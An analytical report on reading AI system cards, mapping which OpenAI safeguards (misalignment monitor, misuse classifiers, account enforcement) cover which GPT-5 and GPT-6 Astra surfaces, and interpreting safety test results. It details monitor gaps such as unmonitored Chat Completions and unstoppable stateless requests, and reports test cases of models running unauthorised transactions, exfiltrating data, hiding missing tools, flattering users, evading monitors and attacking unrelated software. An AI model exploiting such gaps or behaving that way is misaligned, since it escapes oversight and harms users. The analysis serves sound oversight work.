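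For people who aren't logged in, OpenAI suggests that developers send a session ID, but a blocked person could presumably get around the block by starting a new session. Even when users have accounts, OpenAI tells developers that blocks will be effective only if developers stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

This also matters to people who never see the API. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that a software company built on GPT-5. Whether OpenAI can single out a staff member who misuses it depends on a line in the software company's code. The hospital can't find out from OpenAI's documents whether that line is there, so its purchasing manager should ask the software company.

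### When "may" turns out to mean something

In the API passage, OpenAI also writes that it may require developers to provide payment or identity information, and that those who haven't may be unable to query the two named models, or may be "restricted in how they can query" them. Not every "may" is empty, but this is a very weak claim about coverage because a reader can't tell from it which developers OpenAI will check, or what it will stop the others from doing.

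In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the original poster reported that anyone could send ordinary requests to both models, but that streaming required the organisation to verify itself. Another developer said he had to show his face to a camera for an outside company. The reports don't entirely agree. One developer could use GPT-5 without verification but not the mini model, and another got the same error after turning streaming off. Nobody in the thread mentions nano.

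These complaints come from strangers, so they are weak evidence about the details. But a restriction on streaming makes sense given how the monitor works, because streaming can deliver a dangerous answer before a check has finished. OpenAI seems to have used the power it had reserved, at least with some customers. The cell is still "conditional", because the forum thread shows what happened to a few people in 2025 and the claim leaves OpenAI free to act differently later. OpenAI is no more definite on its current help page, *API Organization Verification*, where it writes that it "may ask" for verification before customers use certain models or features.

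Other verbs in the card are weaker still. OpenAI was "building" its special access programme for life scientists when it published the card, so the programme was a plan, not yet a safeguard or an exception to one. OpenAI also writes that it "can take action" over harmful answers to customers with Zero Data Retention terms, whose traffic it screens but doesn't keep. "Can" describes an ability, and those customers need a separate column.

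### The finished table

The table below lists the main claims in the GPT-5 card and quotes the words that determine how strong each claim is. Three of the columns cover models that OpenAI leaves out of the monitor claim or products that it doesn't mention in connection with that claim.

| Claim | ChatGPT: thinking, pro and thinking-mini | ChatGPT: main and main-mini | API: gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini | API: gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-chat-latest | Microsoft's products |
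|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion training ("all of the GPT-5 models") | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Training to refuse help with biological weapons ("trained") | Stated | Not stated | Stated | Not stated | Conditional on the model each product uses |
| Misuse monitor for biology runs ("100%", "runs for all") | Stated | Not stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Monitor holds back an answer until it has checked it | Stated | Not stated | Conditional ("may") | Not stated | Not stated |
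| OpenAI finds and bans individual abusers | Stated, though a ban is only a "may" | Not stated | Conditional on the developer sending safety_identifier | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI checks a developer's identity | Not stated | Not stated | Conditional ("may require") | Not stated | Not stated |

This table uses the version of the card that OpenAI last marked as amended on 24 April 2026, when it added a chapter on monitoring the model's reasoning. That date belongs in the notes along with the explanation for nano.

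No cell reads "excluded", and someone skimming the card could easily conclude that the monitor covers everything. The gaps show up only when nano and the fast models have their own columns. At launch, a developer could move an app from gpt-5-mini to gpt-5-nano by changing one word in her code, which cut her bill by four-fifths. The change also moved her from a model with a stated monitor to one without, and the card didn't mention the difference.

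## Comparing a card's summary with its detailed text: monitoring of GPT-6 Astra

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI named the models it monitored in the same sentence as its "100%" claim, so a careful reader could see the limits immediately. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI makes a broad claim about the misalignment monitor in the opening summary and gives the limits nine chapters later.

OpenAI writes in the summary that it has added this monitoring to "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment of Astra". Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and it is tool-using when the model can also act, for instance by searching the web, running code or calling a function in a customer's own software. If a company builds an agent on Astra, the way its software connects to the model determines whether OpenAI monitors the agent and can stop it when something goes wrong. The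 company could reasonably conclude from the summary alone that OpenAI does monitor it.

### What the safeguards chapter adds

In the chapter on safeguards, OpenAI names three places where it runs the monitor: Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API. It then writes that coverage and the ability to intervene "depend on the product interface". For developers there are three cases:

- **Responses API, linked requests.** OpenAI can tell that the requests belong to one conversation. It monitors them and can stop the conversation automatically.
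- **Responses API, stateless requests.** Each request arrives without an identifier that ties it to the one before. OpenAI monitors these and can send the customer an alert, but it can't join them into a full record of the agent's work or pause the conversation.
- **Chat Completions API.** This is an older interface for the same kind of request. OpenAI doesn't run the misalignment monitor there.

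The developer determines whether her requests are linked, though she may not be thinking about safety when she does. They are linked if OpenAI carries the model's earlier reasoning over from one request to the next, or if her software keeps a connection open using WebSockets. OpenAI's developer page about the monitor also lists compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue, but the card omits it. A developer who used only compaction and read only the card would wrongly conclude that OpenAI couldn't stop her agent.

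The chapter is less specific than the summary about tool use. The summary's claim covers only inference that uses tools, while in the chapter OpenAI names whole products and doesn't mention tools. But the chapter describes the monitor as reviewing an agent's reasoning and actions, so monitoring may well not cover an ordinary ChatGPT conversation in which Astra only writes text. In a coverage table, the safe heading for the ChatGPT column is "ChatGPT, with tools".

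### Whether "all" is still true without Chat Completions

OpenAI says it leaves out Chat Completions because the interface doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. That reason alone doesn't rule out Astra using tools there without reasoning. If Astra could do that, OpenAI would leave some tool-using inference unmonitored, and the summary would be false.

According to the launch-day entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, Astra doesn't support the reasoning setting "none", so developers can't switch its reasoning off, and tool calling with Astra requires the Responses API. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, states the same. If this documentation is accurate, Chat Completions requests to Astra can't use tools, so the exclusion doesn't contradict "all tool-using inference".

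OpenAI's model page for Astra lists Chat Completions as a supported endpoint and function calling as a supported feature. Both entries are correct, but a reader who checked only that page could wrongly conclude that Astra can call functions through Chat Completions.

The rule on calling tools through Chat Completions also varies by model. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can do it if the developer sets reasoning to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra has that setting too, but it can't call tools through Chat Completions at all. GPT-5.6 seems to work like Sol and Luna. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Gpt-5.6 chat completion reasoning effort*, a developer quoted an error message that told him to use the Responses endpoint or turn reasoning off. So the reason in the card is enough for Astra only because Astra always reasons. If OpenAI gave Sol the same monitor with the same exclusion, it couldn't truthfully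 say that the monitor covers "all tool-using inference".

All of this is OpenAI's own account of its interface, but a developer with an API key can check it by sending Astra one Chat Completions request that includes a tool and seeing whether an error comes back.

### Stateless requests, and surfaces missing from the list

The summary is less well supported for stateless requests, because OpenAI's documents disagree about whether it monitors them. In the card, OpenAI writes that it still does, and the developer page has a separate row for them that begins "Monitored". But according to OpenAI's help article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, OpenAI monitors Astra requests in the Responses API "when either persisted reasoning, WebSockets, or OpenAI's compaction is used". Read literally, that excludes stateless requests. Many of those can use tools, so if the help article is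 right, the summary is wrong.

The card and the developer page are probably right, because both explicitly say what happens to stateless requests. The help article is for people whose chat OpenAI has paused or ended, so its writer may have been thinking only of requests that OpenAI can stop. The *Changelog* doesn't settle the question, because its launch entry mentions monitoring in "supported" Responses API requests without defining "supported". A company that relies on stateless requests should ask OpenAI and quote both sentences.

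Two other surfaces are missing from the chapter's list. One is Batch, which Astra supports and which lets developers submit a large set of requests for OpenAI to process later. OpenAI probably treats a batched Responses request like any other stateless one, but neither the card nor the developer page mentions Batch. The other is the Agents API, which OpenAI released in public beta on 10 September, a week after the card. It runs agents on a version of the Codex software that OpenAI manages, so the monitor could easily be there too. But OpenAI hasn't recorded any change to the monitoring passage in the card's log since launch, and Astra's model page doesn't list the Agents API among its endpoints.

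Both cells should read "not stated", even though the summary's "all" includes these surfaces if customers can use Astra with tools on them. The chapter is more specific, and OpenAI does not include these surfaces among the covered products it names there.

### What a stop amounts to

Monitoring and stopping need separate rows in the table, as they did for GPT-5's misuse monitor. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the launch, that when the monitor pauses a task, people in ChatGPT or Codex may have to review the action before continuing, and that on surfaces like the API "the task will stop". The card is less definite. It states that the system "can" pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem, but can't do so for stateless requests.

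Even where OpenAI can stop the agent, the stop may come late. The monitor runs asynchronously, so the agent keeps working without waiting for approval. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour and that harm can occur before it steps in. On the developer page, it adds that a stop doesn't undo what the agent has already done. An alert that OpenAI paused a request means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the customer still has to check whether the work stopped.

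What the user sees also depends on where she uses the model. In ChatGPT and Codex, she can sometimes read an explanation, review the agent's actions and let it continue, with the monitor still running. On a phone, according to OpenAI, the chat may end with no detailed explanation and no way to resume it. The same can happen to customers with Zero Data Retention.

In the API, the developer's software receives an error and can't resume the conversation. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending out actions then and not to retry automatically, so part of the safeguard is in the developer's code. A hospital that buys an agent built on Astra can't see that code, so its purchasing manager should ask the supplier which API the agent uses, whether its requests are linked, and what the software does when it gets the error code misalignment_policy_violation.

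Alerts are the only intervention OpenAI describes for stateless requests, and the customer has to set them up with a webhook, an address on her own server to which OpenAI sends a notice. The card says enterprise customers can use webhooks to track alerts centrally across Codex, ChatGPT and the API. According to the help article, this takes several steps. API alerts need a webhook for each project, while ChatGPT and Codex workspaces have a separate setting that only the workspace's owner can change. Which setup covers Codex depends on how the employee signed in. A customer who sends stateless requests without a webhook presumably receives no alerts.

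### A charitable and a critical reading

On a charitable reading, the summary is accurate. OpenAI limited the claim to tool-using inference, and the one interface it excludes can't use tools with Astra. OpenAI also monitors stateless requests, if the card and the developer page are right. A seven-point summary has no room for a list of endpoints, and OpenAI states the exclusion in the chapter, gives a reason for it and repeats it in its developer documentation.

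Even so, a critic could object to the summary. The qualifier "tool-using" is precise only to someone who already knows that Astra can't use tools in Chat Completions, which OpenAI doesn't quite say in the card. In the summary, OpenAI also calls monitoring "an additional layer of protection", which sounds like more than an alert to a webhook that the customer may not have set up. It writes that the system "parallels our internal setup", but internally it monitors full trajectories (the complete sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions), which it can't assemble from stateless requests.

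Readers of the summary on OpenAI's separate page have to open another document to find the limits. In the card, the summary's point about alignment tests ends with a sentence directing readers to the tests' limitations. The separate page lacks that sentence, which OpenAI probably added to the card on 9 September, when it expanded the discussion of those limitations. Neither copy has an equivalent sentence for monitoring.

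The charitable reading of "all" is probably correct. The critic has the better argument about protection, because nothing in the summary indicates that for some customers the monitor can't stop anything. One extra sentence would have fixed that. A reader filling in a coverage table can use the summary to find out which safeguards to look up, but should base every mark on the chapter.

### The misuse monitor, activation classifiers and account enforcement

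The summary contains nothing specific about the misuse monitor, so someone who reads only the summary misses this safeguard. In the chapter, OpenAI writes that it uses the two-step monitor "for all conversations".

"All" applies to the fast classifier, since the safety reasoner receives only what that classifier passes on. OpenAI names no products or endpoints here, but its help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that ChatGPT, Codex and the API use additional safeguards for "some requests" in these fields. "Some" and "all" can both be right if the fast classifier scans every conversation and only some get the additional check. The developer page says that "other safety checks" still apply to Chat Completions, and these presumably include the misuse monitor.

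The claim about activation classifiers, which can hold back an answer during a further check, is narrower. OpenAI uses this system "for higher risk use cases" but doesn't define the phrase, which could refer to the subject, the customer, the product or the account. The mark is therefore "conditional" on every surface, and the reader can't check the condition. OpenAI also writes that some of the fast classifiers in the misuse monitor, which it uses for all conversations, are based on activations. So a reader could quote the card to support either "activation classifiers run on every Astra conversation" or "activation classifiers run only in higher-risk cases". The limit to higher-risk cases applies to the system that can hold back text while the model is writing it.

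The GPT-5.6 card's summary has different wording for the same safeguards. There, OpenAI writes that Sol and Terra "are served with" activation classifiers, with no mention of higher-risk cases, and that it scans "certain conversations". Set beside Astra's chapter, this looks as though OpenAI cut back the activation classifiers and extended the scanning. Neither change is certain, and the second probably didn't happen:

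- OpenAI describes Astra's activation system as a continuation of the one it first deployed for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. It may have limited that system to higher-risk cases from the start and left the condition out of the summary.
- NeuralTrust, an AI security company, went through the GPT-5.6 card and described the two-step monitor as running on every conversation. By "certain conversations", OpenAI may have meant those that the fast classifier passes on. The phrase is no slip, or at least not a fresh one, because OpenAI had used the same sentence in the card for the GPT-5.6 preview.

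If NeuralTrust is right, the GPT-5.6 summary understates the scanning and perhaps overstates the activation classifiers. A summary can be wrong in either direction, so discounting its claims by a fixed amount isn't enough.

OpenAI's wording is least definite on action against accounts. Both the thresholds and the choice of measure can depend "on the surface and circumstances", and OpenAI doesn't list which measures it uses where. What customers can see of these measures may vary too. Since June, API customers have had a safety dashboard that shows requests OpenAI has blocked, sorted by safety identifier, but the *Changelog* entry mentions only Responses requests.

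The summary and the chapter also differ on the stricter refusals that OpenAI trained into Astra. In the summary, OpenAI says it can make the model more conservative "for users flagged as potentially high risk". In the chapter, it says that for cybersecurity it applies the stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. For biology, it says the boundary "can be enabled in high-risk scenarios", but doesn't state that it has enabled it for anyone. The summary doesn't separate cybersecurity from biology, so the table needs a row for each.

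The table below covers Astra on OpenAI's own surfaces. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure need columns of their own.

| Claim | ChatGPT and Codex, with tools | Responses API, linked requests | Responses API, stateless requests | Chat Completions | Batch and Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment monitor runs | Stated | Stated | Stated, though the help article is narrower | Excluded | Not stated |
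| It can stop the conversation | Stated ("can") | Stated ("can") | Excluded | Excluded | Not stated |
| Customer receives alerts | Conditional on an eligible workspace and a webhook | Conditional on a webhook | Conditional on a webhook | Excluded | Not stated |
| Misuse monitor scans for cyber, biological and chemical risk | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated only through the word "all" |
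| Activation classifiers can pause an answer | Conditional ("higher risk use cases") | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Stricter cyber refusals | Conditional on OpenAI's assessment of the account | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Stricter biology refusals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Action against accounts | Conditional ("vary by product surface") | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

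### What the press repeated

News coverage of the launch repeated the broad version. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, on the education technology site Campus Technology, lists "monitoring of tool-use sessions" among the restrictions on Astra, along with stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption (encrypting saved copies of the model). OpenAI's summary describes isolation and encryption as steps to secure the company's own development and internal use of the model. A university's IT manager could easily read the list as describing what protects her staff.

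Further down, the article describes the monitor in more detail, with examples of an agent accessing sensitive information without authorisation and making destructive changes that nobody requested. OpenAI uses much the same examples in the safeguards chapter, just before it sets out the limits, so the writer may have read that passage or an account of it. The article says the monitor can pause or end an agent's activity, but it omits the exclusion of Chat Completions and the problem with stateless requests.

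Gonzales (2026), in the technology site eWeek, also does not say which interfaces the monitoring covers. He writes that Astra's safeguards monitor the model's reasoning and actions to detect unauthorised behaviour and stop it automatically. That is close to the wording of *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published before the card and its limits were available.

Two articles are a small sample, and neither is promotional. Both give a lot of space to an unfavorable finding from the summary's seven points, that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to, but they leave out the limits that OpenAI describes in chapter 10. Gonzales suggests that companies may need their own logging, access controls and human approvals, which is sensible advice on any interface. But a company whose agent sends stateless requests wouldn't learn from either article that OpenAI can't stop that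 agent automatically, or that the company has to set up its own alerts.

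## Checking which configuration and product the test results describe

A coverage table records which safeguards a developer claims for each surface, but not how well they work. Readers need test scores for that, and can easily attribute a score to the wrong product. Two results on dangerous biology in the Astra card seem to conflict. The model scored 0.998 for safe responses in OpenAI's test, which used no filters. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused only 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse.

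The safeguards almost certainly didn't make Astra worse. OpenAI and SecureBio used different prompts and counted different things. OpenAI credits any response that stays within its policies, which can include a general answer without the dangerous detail. SecureBio counts only outright blocks and responses that don't really answer the question.

A score applies to the configuration that the tester ran, meaning the model version, surrounding software, instructions, tools, settings, and source of the requests. Even minor settings can matter. For example, OpenAI ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity (roughly, the length and detail of the answers) than developers could select in the API. OpenAI also warns in the Astra card that its scores for older models may come from versions later than those it launched.

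The simplest way to record test results is to add a note to the relevant row of the coverage table with the score, the configuration and, if the developer names one, the product. The marks in the cells should stay as they are, because a test can show that a safeguard works where the tester ran it, but not that a customer on another surface has it.

### Tests of the model alone

OpenAI ran its tests of Astra on challenging prompts without system-level safeguards, "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". It built the tests around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

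OpenAI also left out the safeguards when it tested jailbreaks. It had attacker models write prompts to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models, and counted how often each model refused to give unsafe help. On the cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0%. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were aimed at its predecessors, and OpenAI says the older models' low scores were expected. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra is probably harder to trick than those models, even if the test exaggerates the gap.

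The biology results are more extreme. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks and Astra resisted 97.3%. The 5.8% figure is a very poor description of ChatGPT in July, because OpenAI was running classifiers on Sol that the test left out. It might be a fair estimate of how often Sol would resist equally skilled attackers on a route without classifiers.

None of these scores shows which surfaces have classifiers. In the jailbreak chapter, OpenAI mentions additional safeguards in production but names no products. The GPT-5 card explains that the gap between a model-only score and a perfect one is the share of cases, in a deliberately hard test set, that other safeguards have to catch. For Astra on the cybersecurity jailbreaks, that share is 8.5%. A misuse monitor may catch those cases on surfaces stated to have one, but elsewhere they may reach the user.

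Testers sometimes remove instructions as well as filters. OpenAI puts a standard developer prompt in all its own apps, partly to stop the model from misleading users about its work, but it left this prompt out when it tested for that kind of deception. In one test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, without access to the search tool, and checks whether the final answer admits that the tool was unavailable. On an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%, both at maximum reasoning effort.

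People who use Sol in ChatGPT get the standard prompt, so 77.8% probably overstates the problem for them. A developer who calls Sol through the API writes her own prompt, so the test matches her product more closely than it matches ChatGPT. If she hasn't considered what her app should do when a tool breaks, she has reason to take the number seriously.

OpenAI ran another group of tests with and without the confirmation policy. The models worked in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales tools, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table gives the share of cases that ended in a harmful outcome nobody had asked for.

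| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

OpenAI labels the results obtained with the policy "default for users". But API developers can customise the policy, and weakening it would bring a product's results closer to those in the "no policy" columns. This makes little difference for Astra on these tests, but for Sol it could mean about five times as many unauthorised transactions.

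### Whether to test the model or the whole system

Some critics think developers put too much weight on the model. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that current safety efforts are limited because safety isn't a property of a model. Trying to make a model that nobody can misuse, they write, is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". In the essay itself, they argue that the assumption that safety is a model property leads companies to invest heavily in red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) before a release, and policymakers to look for an amount of training computation above which the risks justify intervention.

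In cybersecurity, for example, the same proof-of-concept exploit may let a defender confirm that a flaw is real or let an attacker break in. No score for the model alone can show whether OpenAI gives vetted access to the right people.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This fits how developers release models. Trained refusals cover more products and endpoints than filters do, so the two are worth measuring separately.

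Testing the bare model also usually gives a more cautious measure. If a model refuses dangerous requests by itself, its score is still informative when a filter fails or a reseller never installed one. A good filter can give the whole system a good score even if the model is weak, and customers on a route without the filter get the weak model. OpenAI could have hidden a result like GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8% by reporting only a whole-system score.

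This reasoning works when the product adds only protection to the model. But products also add tools, memory and longer jobs, which can create problems that a short test prompt won't reveal. In a test of dots, OpenAI gave Astra a first task, then several related ones, then a final task, all in the same environment. Astra's permissions often changed between tasks, sometimes without the user announcing it. With five tasks in between, 8.6% of samples contained a moderate breach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and with ten, 19.7% did. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

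Model-only tests also can't measure how much legitimate work a filter blocks. A life sciences company may care about this as much as about dangerous requests that get through.

A refusal score for the model alone is a reasonable lower bound for a product or endpoint that only adds filters. For an agent with access to a company's email, the score is one piece of evidence among several, and the company should look for tests of agents that do similar work.

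### Tests with the safeguards on

OpenAI compares Astra's 82.9% in the SecureBio test with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also allowed fewer benign requests, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%. The 17.1% of SecureBio's requests that Astra didn't refuse aren't necessarily dangerous failures, because SecureBio chose which requests deserved a refusal and OpenAI may permit some of them on purpose. SecureBio also noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers a model does give can vary a lot in risk.

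It is harder to tell which customers get the version of Astra that was tested. OpenAI writes that SecureBio had two safeguarded configurations and that the refusal test used "a safeguard configuration", but it doesn't describe the software or who gets it. SecureBio's scoring includes blocks, so a filter was probably running. The configuration could be the one ordinary customers get, or it could include Astra's stricter biology refusals. If it was the stricter one, the version most people use has weaker safeguards than the 82.9% result suggests.

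A buyer should ask OpenAI which products run the configuration that SecureBio tested. If she gets the model from a cloud company, she needs to ask that company too. Until she has an answer, she can record the score in her notes as "product unknown".

Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections across coding, computer use and tool use. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the version that Gray Swan tested as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", which could mean safeguards trained into the weights or software running alongside the model. A firm that builds its own browsing agent on Astra would get the trained safeguards but perhaps not the software.

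OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organisations a testing API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. The testers found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is fairly strong evidence for the safeguards as a whole, since the testers could see more than ordinary attackers can. But customers don't use that API, and the result applies only to products that run the same set of safeguards.

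In the card, OpenAI scored Astra's behaviour with teenagers "with U18 protections in place", so those scores don't apply to an app that never tells the model a user is 15. It also ran the tests for conversations about self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI doesn't say which surfaces have it. It seems more feasible in ChatGPT, which can recognise a returning user, than in the API for customers with Zero Data Retention terms.

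### Results from one product's traffic

Some scores come from real use of a product or from prompts that resemble it. These are often the most realistic scores in a card and the most closely tied to one product surface.

OpenAI tested how often GPT-5 made factual errors on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, as it is by default in ChatGPT. The share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for its predecessor, o3, and 26% lower for the fast model, gpt-5-main, than for GPT-4o. Another model with web access graded the responses, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time.

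OpenAI notes that many API requests don't use browsing, so it also tested the thinking models on public sets of open-ended questions with browsing on and off. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where gpt-5-thinking without web access got 40% of the questions wrong and o3 got 46%.

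A developer whose app doesn't browse should ignore the 65% figure and decide whether her users' questions are more like the open-ended sets or more like SimpleQA. If she uses the fast model, she has only SimpleQA to go on, because OpenAI didn't report its results on the open-ended questions. On SimpleQA, the fast model was wrong 47% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

The card's figures on sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, have a similar limit. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with the latest GPT-4o in early A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. OpenAI doesn't name the product, but the free and paid users were almost certainly using ChatGPT. OpenAI calls the figures preliminary, and because they are relative, they don't show how common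 sycophancy still was.

Some of that improvement should reach the API, because OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models against sycophancy rather than relying on instructions in the system message. The sycophancy score also fell on a fixed set of test messages, from 0.145 to 0.052 (lower is better). How much sycophancy would fall in another company's app is unknown, because that app has different users and instructions. A developer who calls the API model named "gpt-5" shouldn't quote the 69%, because that is the thinking model, for which OpenAI gives only the fixed-message score, 0.040.

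Test traffic can also come from OpenAI's own staff. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, and used its monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra got 34 flags at the second-highest severity level or above, and Sol got 73. OpenAI says the results are most useful as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. Anyone quoting the summary's "roughly half as many flags" should include the words "internal Codex tasks".

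Red teaming can also be specific to a product. Two outside groups spent two weeks using prompt injections to attack ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. They reported 47 findings. OpenAI identified 10 as notable and changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before the GPT-5 launch. A software company that built its own email connector on the GPT-5 API got none of those fixes.

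### Tests borrowed from another product

OpenAI's scores for GPT-5's misuse monitor come from tests it ran for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that could browse and carry out tasks. GPT-5 used the same monitoring models, so OpenAI reprinted the old results instead of testing the models again. In those tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of the conversations about biology. The slower reasoning model caught 84% of what it was meant to flag, and about a third of the content it flagged was harmless.

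Reusing the results is defensible because the same classifier will label the same text in much the same way, whatever its source. But GPT-5 produces different text from ChatGPT agent, and its safe-completion training probably results in more borderline answers for the monitor to classify. GPT-5 was also the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology to be offered through the API.

Other tests in the card partly fill the gap, and they are easy to use because OpenAI groups its red teaming by whether it took place on an internal platform, in the API or inside ChatGPT. In one API campaign, 19 people with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks in gpt-5-thinking. They reported 46, and OpenAI thought three of these contained specific information that would be useful for building a weapon. OpenAI writes that the monitor "would have" blocked those three, so it seems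 to have checked this afterwards.

FAR.AI, another outside group, spent 80 hours attacking the safeguards through the API. It found one potential way past the monitoring system, though the quality of the answers dropped substantially. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, had access to prototypes of the safeguards and found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI said it was patching the jailbreak and argued that creating it in practice would have triggered enough flags to get the account banned.

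The evidence for gpt-5-thinking in the API is direct and moderately reassuring. There is much less evidence for gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI ran the monitor on that model too, but the biology red-teaming campaigns in which OpenAI names a model all used gpt-5-thinking. The score for mini's monitor comes from ChatGPT agent, and no red teaming of mini supports it. A note beside the "stated" mark should explain this.

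### The same model in Codex and dots

Codex and dots both run on Astra, but OpenAI ran some tests in both products instead of applying the Codex results to dots. Testing in both products is the best evidence a card can offer that a safeguard works in both.

The misuse safeguards performed about equally well in dots and Codex. The block rate was 92% in both for requests for exploit development and red teaming, which OpenAI reserves for approved Daybreak customers. For high-risk cyber activity, it was 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex.

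Dots and Codex also had similar results on tests of unintended actions. OpenAI used a harder selection of the workplace tests it had first designed for ChatGPT Work, and the overall rate of severe misalignment was 0.84% in dots and slightly higher in Codex. The finished products are therefore similarly safe on these tests. But dots use different software and a custom confirmation policy, so these results don't establish how Astra would behave in dots with the Codex policy, or in an outside developer's agent with no policy.

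OpenAI also repeated its message-board test in dots, and Astra took no unauthorised action in either product. It engaged with the board in 27% of the main card's samples and in none of the dots samples, probably because the dots policy restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it. A developer could copy that rule into her own instructions.

Some numbers in the dots appendix don't measure dots itself. To study persistence, OpenAI gave Astra a simulated clock and a time budget of up to a year, then reran several of its alignment tests to see whether having more time changes the model's behaviour. But a clock is only one part of the product. For one of these tests, OpenAI says it also ran the dots software separately and saw similar behaviour, but it left those results off the chart. Readers can look for the phrase "dots harness" to check whether a score belongs in the dots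 column.

### Outside tests with the classifiers off

Testers measuring a model's capabilities often ask for its safeguards to be turned off. SecureBio tested Astra's capabilities without OpenAI's production classifiers, and for some tests it used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI prepares for testing so that refusals don't interfere. When SecureBio asked that version to reproduce biological AI models from scientific papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores help show how much damage would be possible if every safeguard failed, but they don't describe any product that ordinary customers can buy.

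Refusals complicate the scoring even without classifiers. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%. The score was 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct to get an upper limit on what the model knows. Someone could quote either number as "Astra's score".

The UK AI Security Institute tested what Astra tends to do when left to work on difficult hacking exercises, in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In some runs Astra attacked open-source software unrelated to the exercise, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The wording of the instructions made a large difference, so they are part of the configuration too. OpenAI doesn't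 say in the card whether its classifiers were running.

The institute published its own account in late September. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, and that Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reported the opposite pattern in its own test, also without cyber safeguards, which gave the models very hard hacking problems with an off-limits target planted nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

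The classifiers were off in both tests, so they can't have caused the disagreement. The scenarios were different, and Astra is much better at hacking, so it may finish attacks that Sol would only start. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be fake, which makes it harder to know how it would behave on a real network.

The institute's result gives a company that uses Astra in Codex reason to state the limits of a task explicitly and to check whether the monitors are running. It doesn't estimate how often Codex will attack somebody, which would require running the same test in Codex with the classifiers on.

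## Checking customers on special terms: no data storage and vetted access

Like outside testers, customers with Zero Data Retention or vetted access use a model with some of its safeguards changed. A general claim such as "we monitor all traffic" may be true for both groups of customers even though the monitoring is weaker, because Zero Data Retention leaves no history to review and vetted access lets more through.

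Developers rarely mention these exceptions next to the general claim. Searching a card for "retention", "trusted", "vetted", "verified", "eligible" and "exempt" will find most of them. Searching for "general access" and "standard" also helps, since a developer who uses those words probably offers another kind of access. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that the misuse monitor restricts chained exploit development, but only "for users outside of our trusted access program". That condition appears in a list of examples. Each kind of special terms needs its own column in the coverage table.

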